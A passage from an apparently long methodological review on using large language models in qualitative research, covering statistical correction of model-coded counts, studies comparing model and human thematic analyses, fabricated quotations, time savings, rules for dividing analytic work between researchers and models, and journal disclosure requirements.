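| Corrected count | 260 | 420 |

Each sampled answer represents ten, so the researcher multiplies the net correction by ten. The model's codes give the same rate of blame for both shifts. After correction, blame comes up in 26% of day-shift answers and 42% of night-shift answers, a difference of 16 percentage points, give or take about 10. The hand-coded answers alone would give a difference of 18 points, give or take about 12. Adding the model's codes therefore makes the estimate a little more precise, but without the hand-coded sample the researcher would have found no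 difference between the shifts.

Statisticians have developed this idea into general methods, including prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL). In its simplest form, DSL replaces the code on each sampled passage with

corrected code = model's code + (hand code − model's code) / π

where π is the probability that the passage was drawn, here 0.1. Passages outside the sample keep the model's code. A missed mention becomes 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, and a wrongly coded answer becomes 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. These numbers mean nothing for a single nurse, but they average out correctly over the group. The full method uses a fitted prediction in place of the model's raw code. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including an R package called dsl. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026),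 keeping the model's probability for each label, and not only its top choice, also affects how precise the corrected result is.

The correction works however biased the model is, but only if the researcher draws the sample at random, with known probabilities. If she picks passages that look doubtful, she will miss errors in passages that seem correctly coded. She also has to code the sample without seeing the model's codes, or she might accept some of the 16 misses and shrink the corrected difference.

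Hand coding also contains errors. Analyst 1 in Hill and colleagues' study found only 28% of what the panel coded, and a correction based on that analyst's work would have pulled the counts towards the analyst's reading. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose that ordinary coders label the random sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. The expert can review the coders' disagreements more often than their agreements, but must review some agreements too, because two coders can make the same mistake. In simulations, the method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. Chew and Williams note that it recovers the label an expert would assign under the agreed procedure. That procedure may still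 fail to capture fear of blame.

In Baumann and colleagues' tests, correction brought false positives down to about the usual 5% with as few as 100 hand-coded texts, at least with one of the two methods they tried. But it also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model codes. With 1,000 hand-coded texts, using those alone gave the best balance of errors on average, so a team that can code that many answers by hand may not need the model for this purpose. With only 100, a corrected analysis will probably find large differences but miss small ones.

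Correcting a total also does not fix the individual codes. The researcher now knows that the model missed roughly 160 night-shift answers about blame, but she has read only 16 of them and would still have to find the rest to understand what those nurses were afraid of.

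## Evidence on developing themes from the data

When the codes are fixed, a scorer can check a model's decisions one at a time. Themes are harder to compare because two analysts can divide the same material differently. Suppose the researcher in the tablet study has one theme, that nurses are held responsible for a system they do not control, and a model returns two, "fear of blame" and "distrust of the tablet". The model may have split her theme in two, or it may have missed the connection between the two ideas.

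*Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts with LLMs, proposes comparing the model's themes with the researcher's by their supporting passages as well as their wording. If two of the model's themes rest on the same passages as one of the researcher's, the model has probably split that theme. If half of the researcher's passages appear under neither of the model's themes, the model has missed something.

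Studies of theme development often don't separate how well a model covers the topics that human analysts found, how deeply it interprets them, and whether it finds something valid that the analysts missed. Good coverage is only weak evidence of depth, and a score based on similarity to human themes doesn't count new insights.

### How many of the human themes the models found

*Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) compared the themes produced by three models, prompted to act as experts, with the 12 themes from an earlier human analysis. The researchers who did the earlier analysis judged which themes matched. They expressed the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared themes divided by the number of distinct themes in the two lists together.

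| Model | Themes | Jaccard index | Shared themes this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Gemini | 7 | 0.27 | 4 |
| GPT | 5 | 0.21 | 3 |

Even Claude seems to have found only about five of the 12 themes. The index penalizes short lists, though. GPT returned five themes, so even if all of them had matched, it would have scored only 5/12, or 0.42.

Other studies found more overlap. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, people developed nine themes from interviews with health workers about a stress simulation, and two versions of GPT-4o developed six each. Three of the human themes appeared in neither version's set. In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) studied interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth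 injury that commonly causes incontinence. Versa, a secure version of GPT-4o run by the University of California, San Francisco, produced 39 codes, and 35 of them had an equivalent among the human team's 54.

The closest match came from Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models for narrative analysis*. They sorted 138 short stories by people aged 13 to 25 into narratives, meaning recurring kinds of story, and then guided two models through the same steps. Each story continued an opening about a character who is trying to eat more healthily and uses social media. Claude 3 Opus produced counterparts to all four of the researchers' final narratives, and OpenAI's GPT-o1 produced counterparts to three.

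Some of that agreement came from the researchers, who had merged their six initial narratives into four. Claude had kept two of its groups separate where the researchers had merged theirs, so they asked it how it would combine them. Matching four broad narratives is also easier than matching 12 specific themes, so these results can't be compared as if they measured the same ability.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human analyst grouped the same remarks together, whatever they named the groups. The remarks came from interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. Agreement between the two sets of themes was 0.231, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. This is clearly better than chance but far from a close match.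 For example, the model spread the remarks in the analyst's theme of power dynamics across three of its own themes.

### Does the model or the workflow matter more?

Bai and Finkelstein (2026) tested both approaches in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, using 48 interviews from three studies of home rehabilitation systems. Two of the studies involved patients with lung disease, and the third involved patients with a disorder that makes the heart race on standing. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

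Each model followed five workflows. In three, it coded every interview separately, then developed themes either directly or after one or two rounds of merging codes. In the fourth, it merged all the codes in one step. In the fifth, it coded all of a study's interviews in a single conversation.

To compare the results with the original human themes, Bai and Finkelstein used another model to turn each theme description into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. Descriptions with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures:

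similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The published scores average 0.885 for Opus, 0.863 for GPT-5.2 and 0.856 for Gemini. The averages for the five workflows range from 0.864 to 0.872. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.029, compared with only 0.008 between the best and worst workflows.

It is hard to tell what a gap of 0.029 means to a reader. In Bai and Finkelstein's example, model themes that matched a human theme about monitoring one's heart rate during exercise scored between 0.89 and 0.96 against it, but themes about other subjects, such as learning to use the system, still scored between 0.75 and 0.80. All the averages fall in the narrow range between these two sets of scores. Nobody scored two human analyses against each other, so we don't know how similar people's themes would be. Each model also ran each workflow only once, and Gemini, unlike the other two,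 had no extended reasoning mode.

The score can also be high when the LLM's analysis loses detail. In one lung disease study, the human analysis had seven themes. Gemini got its best score for this study (0.866) when it coded all 17 interviews at once and returned three themes. When it coded the interviews separately, it returned 11 themes and scored 0.840. A broad description can resemble several human themes, which raises the average similarity.

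The workflow may matter more than the scores suggest. Gemini wrote about 10 codes per chat session and GPT-5.2 about 25, however much text they received. For the same 17 interviews, Gemini produced 185 codes when it received them one at a time and 10 when it received them all together. An unusual experience that one patient described is much more likely to appear among 185 codes than among 10.

### What "non-inferior" means

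Hill and colleagues, who tested fixed codes on a focus group about an AI exercise tool, also had their two analysts and three AI systems develop codes of their own. The expert panel had written 14 codes for the same transcript and grouped them into five themes. A researcher scored how well each analysis matched each of the panel's codes, from 1 (poor agreement) to 5 (high agreement).

They again used a non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials. A new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects doesn't have to work better than the old one, as long as the data rule out a loss bigger than the margin. Here the margin was half a point, so a system passed if

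lower confidence limit of (system's mean − human mean) > −0.5

| | Mean score | Difference from the human mean of 3.86 | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 3.64 | −0.21 | |
| Human analyst 2 | 4.07 | +0.21 | |
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.07 | +0.21 | Yes |
| QualiGPT | 3.93 | +0.07 | Not shown |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.64 | −0.21 | Not shown |

QualiGPT scored slightly above the human mean but still failed the non-inferiority test. Its 14 scores ranged from 1, for the code on harm from generic advice, to 5, for six other codes, which is too much variation to rule out a true loss of half a point. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that a system is worse than people. Claude's mean was identical to analyst 1's, and the same kind of test on the two analysts' published scores doesn't show that analyst 1 is non-inferior to analyst 2 either.

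ChatGPT-5's pass is similarly modest evidence. For one transcript, its codes resembled the panel's about as closely as two other people's codes did. Hill and colleagues advise caution about the inductive results because there were so few codes.

### Depth of interpretation

Hill and colleagues also compared the analyses qualitatively. They report that the human analysts found more meaning in participants' remarks about peer support, while the models mostly described what was explicit. The scores don't reflect this difference, as the analysts averaged 3.75 and the models 3.83 on the two codes about peer support, so a model can evidently match a code well without saying much about it.

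The four narratives in Jenner and colleagues' study are another example. These are the final labels, in the order in which the researchers matched them:

| Human label | Claude's label |
|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | Social Media for Good |
| Role models | Learning and Inspiring |
| Social comparison | Social Media for Bad |
| Control | Facing temptation |

Jenner and colleagues say that Claude's narratives mirrored the human ones, and the subject matter was mostly the same. But the first human narrative is about characters who believe they are responsible for seeking out good content and avoiding the bad, while Claude's is about the recipes and encouragement that social media provides. A health campaign based on the human version might teach young people to judge what they see, whereas one based on Claude's might pay for more healthy recipes on Instagram.

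The loss of depth was clearer in the Ugandan study. Versa's themes for the part of the interviews about living with fistula were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which are generic enough to write without reading the transcripts. The human analysts' themes included "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". When Versa was given the human codebook, it added "coping mechanisms" but otherwise did little better.

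Versa's choice of quotations also removed much of what the women had said. One woman explained that when she had no soap, she hung her soiled cloths out to dry unwashed and worried about what new neighbours would think. Versa kept the neighbours and the smell but cut the cloths and the soap, so a reader can't tell what smelled or why. Another excerpt ended one sentence before the speaker said she had thought of suicide. Versa dropped the women's everyday words for physical work, such as "digging" and carrying a "jerrycan", and kept only the general idea of physical activity.

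These are serious omissions, and anyone can check them against the transcripts. The comparison of themes is more debatable. The human themes "wearing a diaper or padding" and "negative emotions" are also topic summaries by Braun and Clarke's standard, though more specific ones. Pechilis and colleagues also prompted Versa again to condense its 17 analyses into one, and they acknowledge that this step may have lost information. A current model given whole transcripts might well keep more of the women's accounts.

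The study of disabled students shows how much the evaluation of a model's codes depends on who judges them. One of its authors rated six of the model's codes on how well they interpreted a remark and whether they risked misrepresenting the speaker. One student worried that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code kept the word "ableism", but the model's code was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Losing that word matters in a study of disabled people's experiences, and the author was right to flag it.

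Another of her ratings is harder to accept. A student said the robot seemed so lifelike that they took time to think of a question, but then the robot didn't let them continue. The human code was "Lifelike", while the model's was "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking", which got the lowest rating for interpretation. But the interruption was the problem, and someone redesigning the robot would learn more from the model's code. The author knew which codes came from the model and rated only those. A judge who saw both codes without their sources might have preferred the human code in the first case and the model's in the second.

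Several studies describe a similar difference in emphasis. Hill and colleagues found that human analysts wrote about personal and emotional experience, while the models wrote about systems that needed redesigning. In the study of health workers, the human analysis also put more weight on emotional distress, and the GPT-4o analyses put more on procedures and systemic factors. Neither emphasis is wrong, since they suit different purposes. A hospital choosing new software may find the focus on systems more useful, but a researcher who wants to know what an illness is like would need the focus on personal experience.

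### Themes that people had missed

The best evidence of new insight comes from the study of borderline personality disorder. All three models proposed themes that the human analysis lacked, and the original researchers checked these against the interviews. They judged one new theme from each model to be insightful: fragile moments of coherence from GPT, a feeling of otherness and a longing to be normal from Gemini, and the ways distress showed in the body from Claude. The researchers had reason to defend their own 12 themes, which makes their approval more credible. However, they judged only three new themes insightful, and a second human team might have found those too.

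In the study of health workers, GPT-4o produced a code on ethical considerations that was missing from the human codes used for comparison. Those human codes covered only five of the project's research questions, and the team had a code on violated morals and values under a sixth. The difference came from how the team had divided up the project, not from overlooking the topic.

Jenner and colleagues say that the models provided additional insights that enhanced the human analysis. But the models produced only one additional narrative, a miscellaneous group from GPT-o1 called "Unique Narratives", and the researchers decided that it didn't adequately describe any of the stories. The benefits they discuss came largely from explaining each step and checking each result, which brought them closer to the data and made them think harder about their own biases. Reviewing a colleague's analysis might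 have had the same benefits.

Versa had four codes that the human team lacked, including one for multiple surgeries. The team explains that women often didn't specify which operation they meant, and that the wider study collected surgical histories by other means. This is a sensible reason to leave the code out, but the team's own codebook was the standard, and nobody independent judged whether the code would have been useful.

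### Fabricated quotations and other errors in the evidence

In these comparisons, the share of fabricated quotations ranges from almost none to half, against an average of 58% in the Copilot test.

| Study and system | Excerpts | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues, three systems | 168 | 2 did not match the transcript or support the code; 14 were a researcher's words; 5 matched only partly |
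| *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis*, GPT-4o alone | 417 | 11 contained only the interviewer's words; 2 were irrelevant; 8 had small unmarked or minor edits |
| *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis*, GPT-4o with a knowledge base | 251 | 68 were summaries; 2 contained only the interviewer's words |
| Pechilis and colleagues, Versa without a codebook | 8 | Half were not real quotations |
| Pechilis and colleagues, Versa with the human codebook | 11 | 2 were paraphrases; 1 had the wrong participant |

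Hill and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.2% and a total error rate of 12.4%. They counted evidence as hallucinated if it was fabricated or did not support the code, and all such evidence came from QualiGPT. Most of the other errors arose because the systems coded remarks by the researchers running the group, even though the instructions told them not to and the transcript labelled the speakers. These errors could matter a great deal, because a model that codes a facilitator's question, such as "Do you worry about privacy?", adds a worry to the analysis that no participant expressed.

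Four of the five rows name GPT-4o or Versa, a product built on it. The results in those rows range from a few small edits to half the quotations being false, so the procedure must make a large difference. Hill and colleagues required a verbatim quotation and a segment number for every code, whereas Versa produced its final analysis from a prompt that condensed 17 earlier analyses, without the transcripts. One of Versa's false quotations begins "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress", which is how a summary refers to a participant. Versa probably put quotation marks around a line from one of its own summaries.

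In the study by Jenner and colleagues, Claude made a different error by attaching excerpts to the wrong participants. A program that only checks whether a quotation appears somewhere in the dataset would miss this error, so it also has to check that the participant's number matches. Claude also struggled to assign all 138 stories to a narrative until the researchers gave it the stories one by one.

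### How much time the models saved

| Study | People | Model-based analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pechilis and colleagues | 15 hours for the codebook and write-up; 74 hours with coding | 2.5 hours for codes and write-up |
| *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis* | About 110 hours | About 40 hours |
| Jenner and colleagues | About 64 hours | About 35 hours with Claude; about 12 with GPT-o1 |

Claude's first analysis of the stories took about a minute. Preparing the data, refining the procedure and reviewing the output took the other 35 hours or so. GPT-o1 took less time largely because that preparation was already done. A team that runs one small study may therefore save much less time than one that reuses the procedure many times.

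The sixfold time saving in the Ugandan study excludes the 59 hours that people spent applying their codes to the transcripts, because Versa did not do that task. The comparison is fair for the tasks it covers, but only the human team ended up with a fully coded set of interviews. Those 59 hours of close reading probably also helped the team choose better quotations.

### Who judged, and what they knew

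| Study | Who made the reference themes | Who compared the analyses | Did they know the source? | Could a new theme earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | A panel of three | A qualitative researcher | Not reported | Only in the written comparison |
| Pechilis and colleagues | The research team | One member, with two others reviewing | Yes | Noted, but not assessed independently |
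| Jenner and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Yes | Yes |
| Bai and Finkelstein | The original study teams, including Finkelstein | A similarity score | Not applicable | No |
| *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis* | One specialist in disability | Similarity scores and one author | The author did | No |
| *Computational Phenomenology* | The original researchers | The same researchers, plus two outside experts | The outside experts learned only afterwards | Yes |

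In most of these studies, the human analysis was the standard, and the people who produced it or their colleagues helped judge the model against it. Their involvement can bias the comparison against the model, since people tend to find their own themes convincing, but it can also favour the model. Jenner and colleagues worked with Ipsos, a market research company that provided its own AI platform and two analysts, and the team had spent months making the method work. Neither side was a neutral judge, although they declare no conflict of interest and no money changed hands.

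The human analysis of borderline personality disorder was also much longer than the models' analyses, at 2,031 words compared with between 220 and 681. A reader who finds the human analysis deeper may partly be responding to its length.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, the rapid review, covered 42 studies published up to December 2025 and found the same general pattern. Agreement between models and people was often above 80% for descriptive themes but around 30% for themes that depended on culture. The 30% figure comes from a single study, in which Sakaguchi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to analyse Japanese interviews. ChatGPT accounted for nearly two-thirds of the model uses across the review, so the pattern may not hold for other or newer models. In one of the studies, assessors rated ChatGPT-4's analysis higher than human analyses for credibility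 and consistency but lower for depth.

### The comparison that is missing

The review recommends a hybrid approach, in which models help with the data and people remain responsible for interpretation. This may be good advice, but comparing a model alone with people alone can't establish it. A team that starts from a model's themes might correct their shallowness and produce a better report than the model or people would alone, or it might accept them and produce a report no deeper than the model's. A team that leads the analysis itself, with a model's help, might do better or worse than people who use no model.

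None of these studies assigned analysts to either human-led or LLM-led analysis of the same interviews and then had people judge the reports without knowing which method produced them. The experiment by Choi and colleagues comes closest, with two policy experts developing topics using GPT-4's list and two working without it. But the groups were small, the unaided pair used no model at all, and nobody judged the topics blind. The researchers whom Nyaaba and colleagues observed consistently kept the human codes when they conflicted with the model's, so their final codes can't show which were better.

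A proper trial would randomly assign trained analysts to human-led or LLM-led analysis. Both groups would get the same interviews, research question, model and number of hours. The human-led group would write their themes before using the model, and the LLM-led group would start from the model's themes. A third group, working without a model, would show whether either approach improved on ordinary practice.

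Each analyst would write a report of a fixed length in a common format. The judges should know the interviews well but have no part in the analyses. They could pool the themes from all the reports, decide which ones the interviews support, and then count how many of the supported themes each report contains. This way, no single human analysis has to serve as the standard, and a sound new theme counts regardless of which analyst found it. The judges would rate depth separately, and a program could check the quotations. At the end, the judges should guess which mode produced each report, to test whether the blinding worked. In the borderline personality disorder study, the two outside experts did something similar when they ranked four analyses by how likely each was to come from an AI.

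Such a trial would need many more people than any of these studies had. The unit that counts is the analyst, since 10 themes from one person are not 10 independent results. For a usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of analysts in each group is roughly

n = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A large difference (d = 0.8) would take 25 analysts in each group, and a medium one (d = 0.5) would take 64. At 15 hours each, 50 analysts would need 750 hours, and 128 would need 1,920. Having every analyst work on two sets of interviews, one in each mode, would reduce the numbers, though habits from the first mode might carry over into the second.

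The organisers would also have to decide how much worse a report could be and still justify the faster method, and they should do so before they see the reports. If an LLM-led analysis takes half the time, a company testing a website might accept a noticeably shallower report, while a researcher studying suicidal thoughts after fistula surgery might accept almost no loss.

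## Rules for dividing the work

No such trial exists, so researchers have to divide the work without knowing which mode produces better reports. Several groups have proposed rules. Some rules divide the work by phase, and others by task, research tradition or how much the AI does.

### By phase

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) divide the work by Braun and Clarke's six phases. People lead the first phase (familiarisation) and the last (writing up), while a model assists with the four in between, from coding to naming the themes. Between phases, people score the output against a rubric and decide whether it is good enough to move on to the next phase.

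In a study of 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, four experts compared human and model codes for 24 interview segments without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%). Much of that lead came from one expert, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72 (53%).

The experts also scored the model's codes on eight criteria, from 1 to 4. The lowest average, 2.59, was for balancing surface and deeper meanings. That may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for codes that summarise surface meaning. The prompt also gave the model the scoring rubric's description of excellent work.

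The main problem with this rule is that phases two to five contain most of the interpretation, so it needs to specify who codes first. A researcher who reads every interview, takes the model's codes and themes, and writes the report has led phases one and six, but the analysis is LLM-led. If she codes the interviews herself and then asks the model for passages she missed, the analysis is human-led, even though the model assisted in phase two.

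The rubric doesn't solve this problem. It assesses the model's codes and themes on criteria such as clarity, relevance and support from the data. No criterion covers missing themes or participants who contradict a theme. One expert also warned that a strong explanation could make a code seem better than it was.

### By degree of involvement

Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, interviewed 15 human–computer interaction researchers, most of them early in their careers. They sorted the uses of AI the interviewees described into three tiers, by how much the AI does on its own. The last column of this table applies the distinction between human-led and LLM-led work to some of their examples.

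| Tier | Use of AI | Who interprets first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Transcribes interviews or calculates agreement between coders | The researcher |
| Moderate | Looks for passages that the researcher forgot to code | The researcher |
| Moderate | Suggests codes that the researcher can accept or reject | Whoever coded the passage first |
| High | Drafts a codebook and revises it after feedback | The model |
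| High | Applies the researcher's codebook while she reviews a random sample | The researcher writes the codes; the model interprets each passage |

The tiers are a poor guide to who leads the interpretation. A model that applies a finished codebook to thousands of passages is in the highest tier, even though a person decided what the codes mean. A model that only suggests codes is in the middle tier, but it can anchor every decision if the researcher sees its suggestions first. Kirsten and colleagues do separate two of their categories by the order of work: the researcher leads when AI makes "suggestions", and the AI produces the first output when there is a "human in the loop". They describe the framework as a map of what researchers would consider, and don't use it to recommend a tier for any particular kind of study.

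One of the uses they describe, conditional autonomy, comes closer to a rule because the model codes alone only where its agreement with people matches people's agreement with one another. The bar is therefore lowest for the most ambiguous codes. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.3 on "fear of blame", a model could qualify with 0.3. Poor agreement between people is a reason to discuss the code before applying it to the rest of the data.

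### By task

*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* describes a study of diabetes care at 12 community health centres in the United States. Its framework has four steps. Researchers first do a small part of a task by hand. Next, they break the task into parts and decide which ones a model could do. They then compare results with and without the model on a small sample. Finally, they apply the method to all the data and record how well it worked.

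To prepare feedback for the centres, researchers summarised each centre by hand in 22 areas of practice, which kept them familiar with the data. GPT-4o then grouped the points from all 12 centres, and OpenAI's o1 model drafted a synthesis for each area. The groupings were close to the researchers' own, but the drafts were too general to act on. For example, the draft on remote appointments attributed differences in use to staff and patient preferences. The human version described a clinic run by medical assistants for patients who still needed tests in person, which another centre could copy. The team therefore kept the model's groupings but wrote the syntheses themselves. In a small test, using the model saved one researcher 30% of the time and another 55%, but each wrote only one synthesis with it and one without.

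The other task was to code 167 interviews, about 1.3 million words, with 19 codes the researchers had defined in advance. They broke the codes into 177 narrower questions, and GPT-4o answered each with short points and supporting quotations. Before using this method on everything, they compared it with manual coding of six interviews for four of the codes. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* reports that the model often treated one person's remark as true of a whole centre. The researchers therefore used its summaries mainly to find quotations, and often went back to the transcripts for context.

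The team estimates that coding everything by hand would have taken one person 93 working weeks. This is based on the 15 hours a researcher spent coding three interviews for four codes, and it assumes that 19 codes would take almost five times as long. Someone who applied all 19 codes in a single reading would probably need much less time. Even so, the saving was probably large enough to matter, because the team had nine months to revise a programme for other health centres.

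This framework is the most useful of the proposals because it can divide two tasks in the same project differently, and because researchers know what good work looks like before they judge the model's. Its weak point is the small comparison, since six interviews from two centres could easily miss a problem that affected the other ten. The team also judged, rather than measured, how much two researchers would differ, and went ahead if the manual and assisted analyses differed by about that much.

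Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo (2026), in *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection*, decide how much autonomy to give the model by asking how much harm an error would do and how hard the work would be to check. The model gets more autonomy when errors would do little harm and checking is easy. They applied this rule to an internal Google survey that produced about 10,000 comments in each round. A researcher wrote the codebook and coded 100 comments by hand. The model coded the next 900, and researchers checked every one. The model then used the checked comments as examples when it coded the rest.

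Both questions are good, but Zhou and colleagues answer the first too quickly when they call coding a single comment low-risk. The same error repeated across 500 comments can change which problem gets fixed, even if it hardly matters in one. The check was also less independent than it looks, because researchers could see the model's codes while they reviewed the 900 comments. Any wrong code they accepted became an example for the model to follow. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 900 codes the researchers changed, which would have been useful evidence.

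Pi and colleagues suggest writing down in advance what kind of output a task needs, what evidence would justify it and which risks are acceptable. They think models may plausibly make more errors on tasks that require deeper interpretation, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

### By tradition

*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) divides qualitative research into "small-q" and "Big Q", terms from Kidder and Fine. Small-q research aims for objectivity and includes coding reliability approaches, while Big Q research includes reflexive thematic analysis. Karhu and colleagues think models can be useful for small-q analysis, but advise against using them for Big Q analysis unless the researcher is an expert in both qualitative research and generative AI and knows the philosophy of science well.

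They even suggest that a small-q study could leave people out of the analysis if several models agreed closely enough. This goes too far, because the models can all make the same mistake. Researchers who value accuracy have at least as much reason as any others to have people code a sample independently.

For interpretive research, Nguyen-Trung and Friese (2026) would instead replace line-by-line coding with a dialogue about the data, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. The model supplies summaries, quotations and contrasting perspectives, and the researcher works out how and why things happened and what they mean for the study. Nguyen-Trung and Friese agree that automated coding can't reproduce interpretive analysis. But they argue that people code because they can't hold a whole dataset in memory, and that a model doesn't have this limitation.

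This rule also depends on whether the researcher or the model interprets the interviews first. If the researcher opens the dialogue by asking what the participants said about grief, the first interpretation she sees is the model's summary, which has already selected what to mention. If she has read the interviews and written down her own view, she can use the same question to test it. Coding helps memory, but it also makes the analyst stop at passages that seem dull on a first reading. Glessmer would happily use a model to find a half-remembered quotation, but is wary of its summaries, which are easy to accept under time pressure. Karhu and colleagues note that Friese represents a start-up that develops AI for qualitative analysis, so she has an interest in the answer.

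Jowsey and colleagues start from methodological congruence, as Nguyen-Trung and Friese do, but reach the opposite rule. A researcher's tradition therefore doesn't determine how she should use a model, though it helps determine whether an agreement score is a useful check on the work.

### Two invented projects

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 one-line comments about its online booking service and wants to know which complaints are most common. In a second project, a researcher has recorded 20 long interviews with people whose spouse or partner has died, and wants to understand how they live with the loss. The division below puts a person first in both projects, but gives the model much more to do with the hospital comments.

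| | 5,000 comments | 20 bereavement interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who codes first | A researcher codes 300 random comments and writes the codebook; the model codes the other 4,700 | The researcher codes every interview and writes her themes; the model then searches for missed passages and contrary cases |
| What people check | The model's counts, using a new random sample; all comments that fit no code | Every passage the model returns, in context; the model's answer for each interview on whether it contradicts a theme |
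| Coded without seeing model output | 700 comments: the first 300 and a check sample of 400 | All 20 interviews |
| What would change the choice | Whether the survey will be repeated; whether a rare complaint could be serious | The number of interviews; the purpose of the study; what participants agreed to |

The first 300 comments are there to show the researcher what people complain about. If a complaint appears in 1% of all comments, the chance that she sees it at least once is

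1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The researcher uses the 400 comments in the check sample to correct the model's totals. With those comments alone, the researcher could estimate the frequency of a complaint that appears in 10% of comments to within about 3 percentage points, but would find only about four examples of a complaint that appears in 1%, too few for a reliable count. If one of the rare complaints is that the system cancels urgent appointments without telling anyone, the researcher should read every comment that the model puts under that code, along with an extra sample of those it doesn't.

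An LLM-led analysis would also be defensible here. If the hospital only wants a list of things to look into, the model could propose the codes, and a poor code might lead to nothing worse than a short discussion. But the researcher could code the 300 comments herself in about two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each, plus some time to write the codebook. She would then have her own list to compare with the model's.

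This project may not need a model at all. At ten seconds per comment, one person could read all 5,000 in about 14 hours. At 30 seconds per comment, they could code them all in about 42 hours. For a single survey, that may be no slower than writing prompts, testing them and correcting the results. A model would be much more useful if the hospital repeated the survey every month, but the researcher would still need to check a new sample of comments each time the model or the booking system changed.

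Most of the proposed rules divide the work on the comments in much the same way, but they differ on the bereavement interviews. A widow might say, "I still buy his bread. It goes to the birds." Under the phase rule, a model might code this as "maintaining routines after loss", which is reasonable. But if she said half an hour earlier that she dreaded the baker asking why she bought less, perhaps she buys the bread to avoid having to tell him. A model that received the whole interview might make this connection too, but a researcher who starts from the model's label has less reason to look for it.

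Zhou and colleagues' two questions suggest giving the model little autonomy here, because a misreading could distort the main finding and only someone who knows the interview well could spot it. Karhu and colleagues would advise most researchers not to use a model, and Jowsey and colleagues would rule out using one. Nguyen-Trung and Friese would allow a dialogue with the model from early on. Letting the model search for contrary cases only after the researcher has written her themes keeps some of the benefit of a second reader. A researcher who agrees with Jowsey and colleagues could ask a colleague to do this search instead.

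She also has little need to delegate the coding. *LLM-TA* gives a rate of a little over three hours per interview, so 20 interviews would take about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. Coding 200 would take around four months. In that case, she might code 40 varied interviews closely, have the model search the other 160, and read a random sample of those in full to see what it missed. The division of work also depends on the purpose. If a charity wanted to know how long families had waited for a death certificate, a model could extract the answers and a person could check each one against the transcript.

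If a better model made fewer errors in the check sample, researchers could justify giving it more of the comments. In a reflexive study, though, the improvement alone would not justify giving the model the first reading of the bereavement interviews.

### What authors have to disclose

Journals have started to set rules, but these don't cover whether a person or a model should interpret the data first. Organization Science's *Data and Methods Transparency* applies to papers submitted from 1 August 2025. Authors should disclose, in the text or footnotes, any use of AI. Qualitative studies should also explain how the data were organised, coded and interpreted, and the journal expects all authors to accurately present the sequence of events that led to their results. If a model proposed the themes before anyone read the interviews, an accurate account would have to include that.

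The journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP) allows authors to use AI for coding and to help identify themes in large datasets. They must independently evaluate and verify its suggestions, and AI should complement, not replace, their own reasoning and direct engagement with sources. This policy would permit some LLM-led analysis, but not a report whose authors had read only the model's themes.

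Many authors still disclose very little about how they used LLMs. The review *How Large Language Models Are Reported in Qualitative Research* found that some papers gave the model version, settings, prompts and validation procedure, while others gave only the model's name. Authors often left out the settings and covered ethics and reflexivity inconsistently.

Researchers are developing a common reporting standard. COREQ is a widely used checklist for reporting interview and focus group studies, and *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (2025) sets out a plan to extend it to language models. The project has consulted 141 experts through a Delphi study, which uses repeated questionnaires to reach a consensus. *COREQ+LLM* describes an emerging guideline with items on reflexivity and on the role and qualifications of the people who operate the model.

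Authors needn't wait for it to write a useful disclosure. "We used AI to assist with coding, under human supervision" could describe either mode. For the booking comments, a better version would be:

> One researcher coded 300 randomly chosen comments and wrote the codebook before using a model. The model coded the other 4,700. The researcher then coded 400 of those 4,700 without seeing the model's codes, and we used the differences to correct the totals.

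The write-up should add the model's version, the date, the prompts and the settings. For the bereavement study, it would also need to include the results of the search for contrary passages.

### Consent and confidentiality

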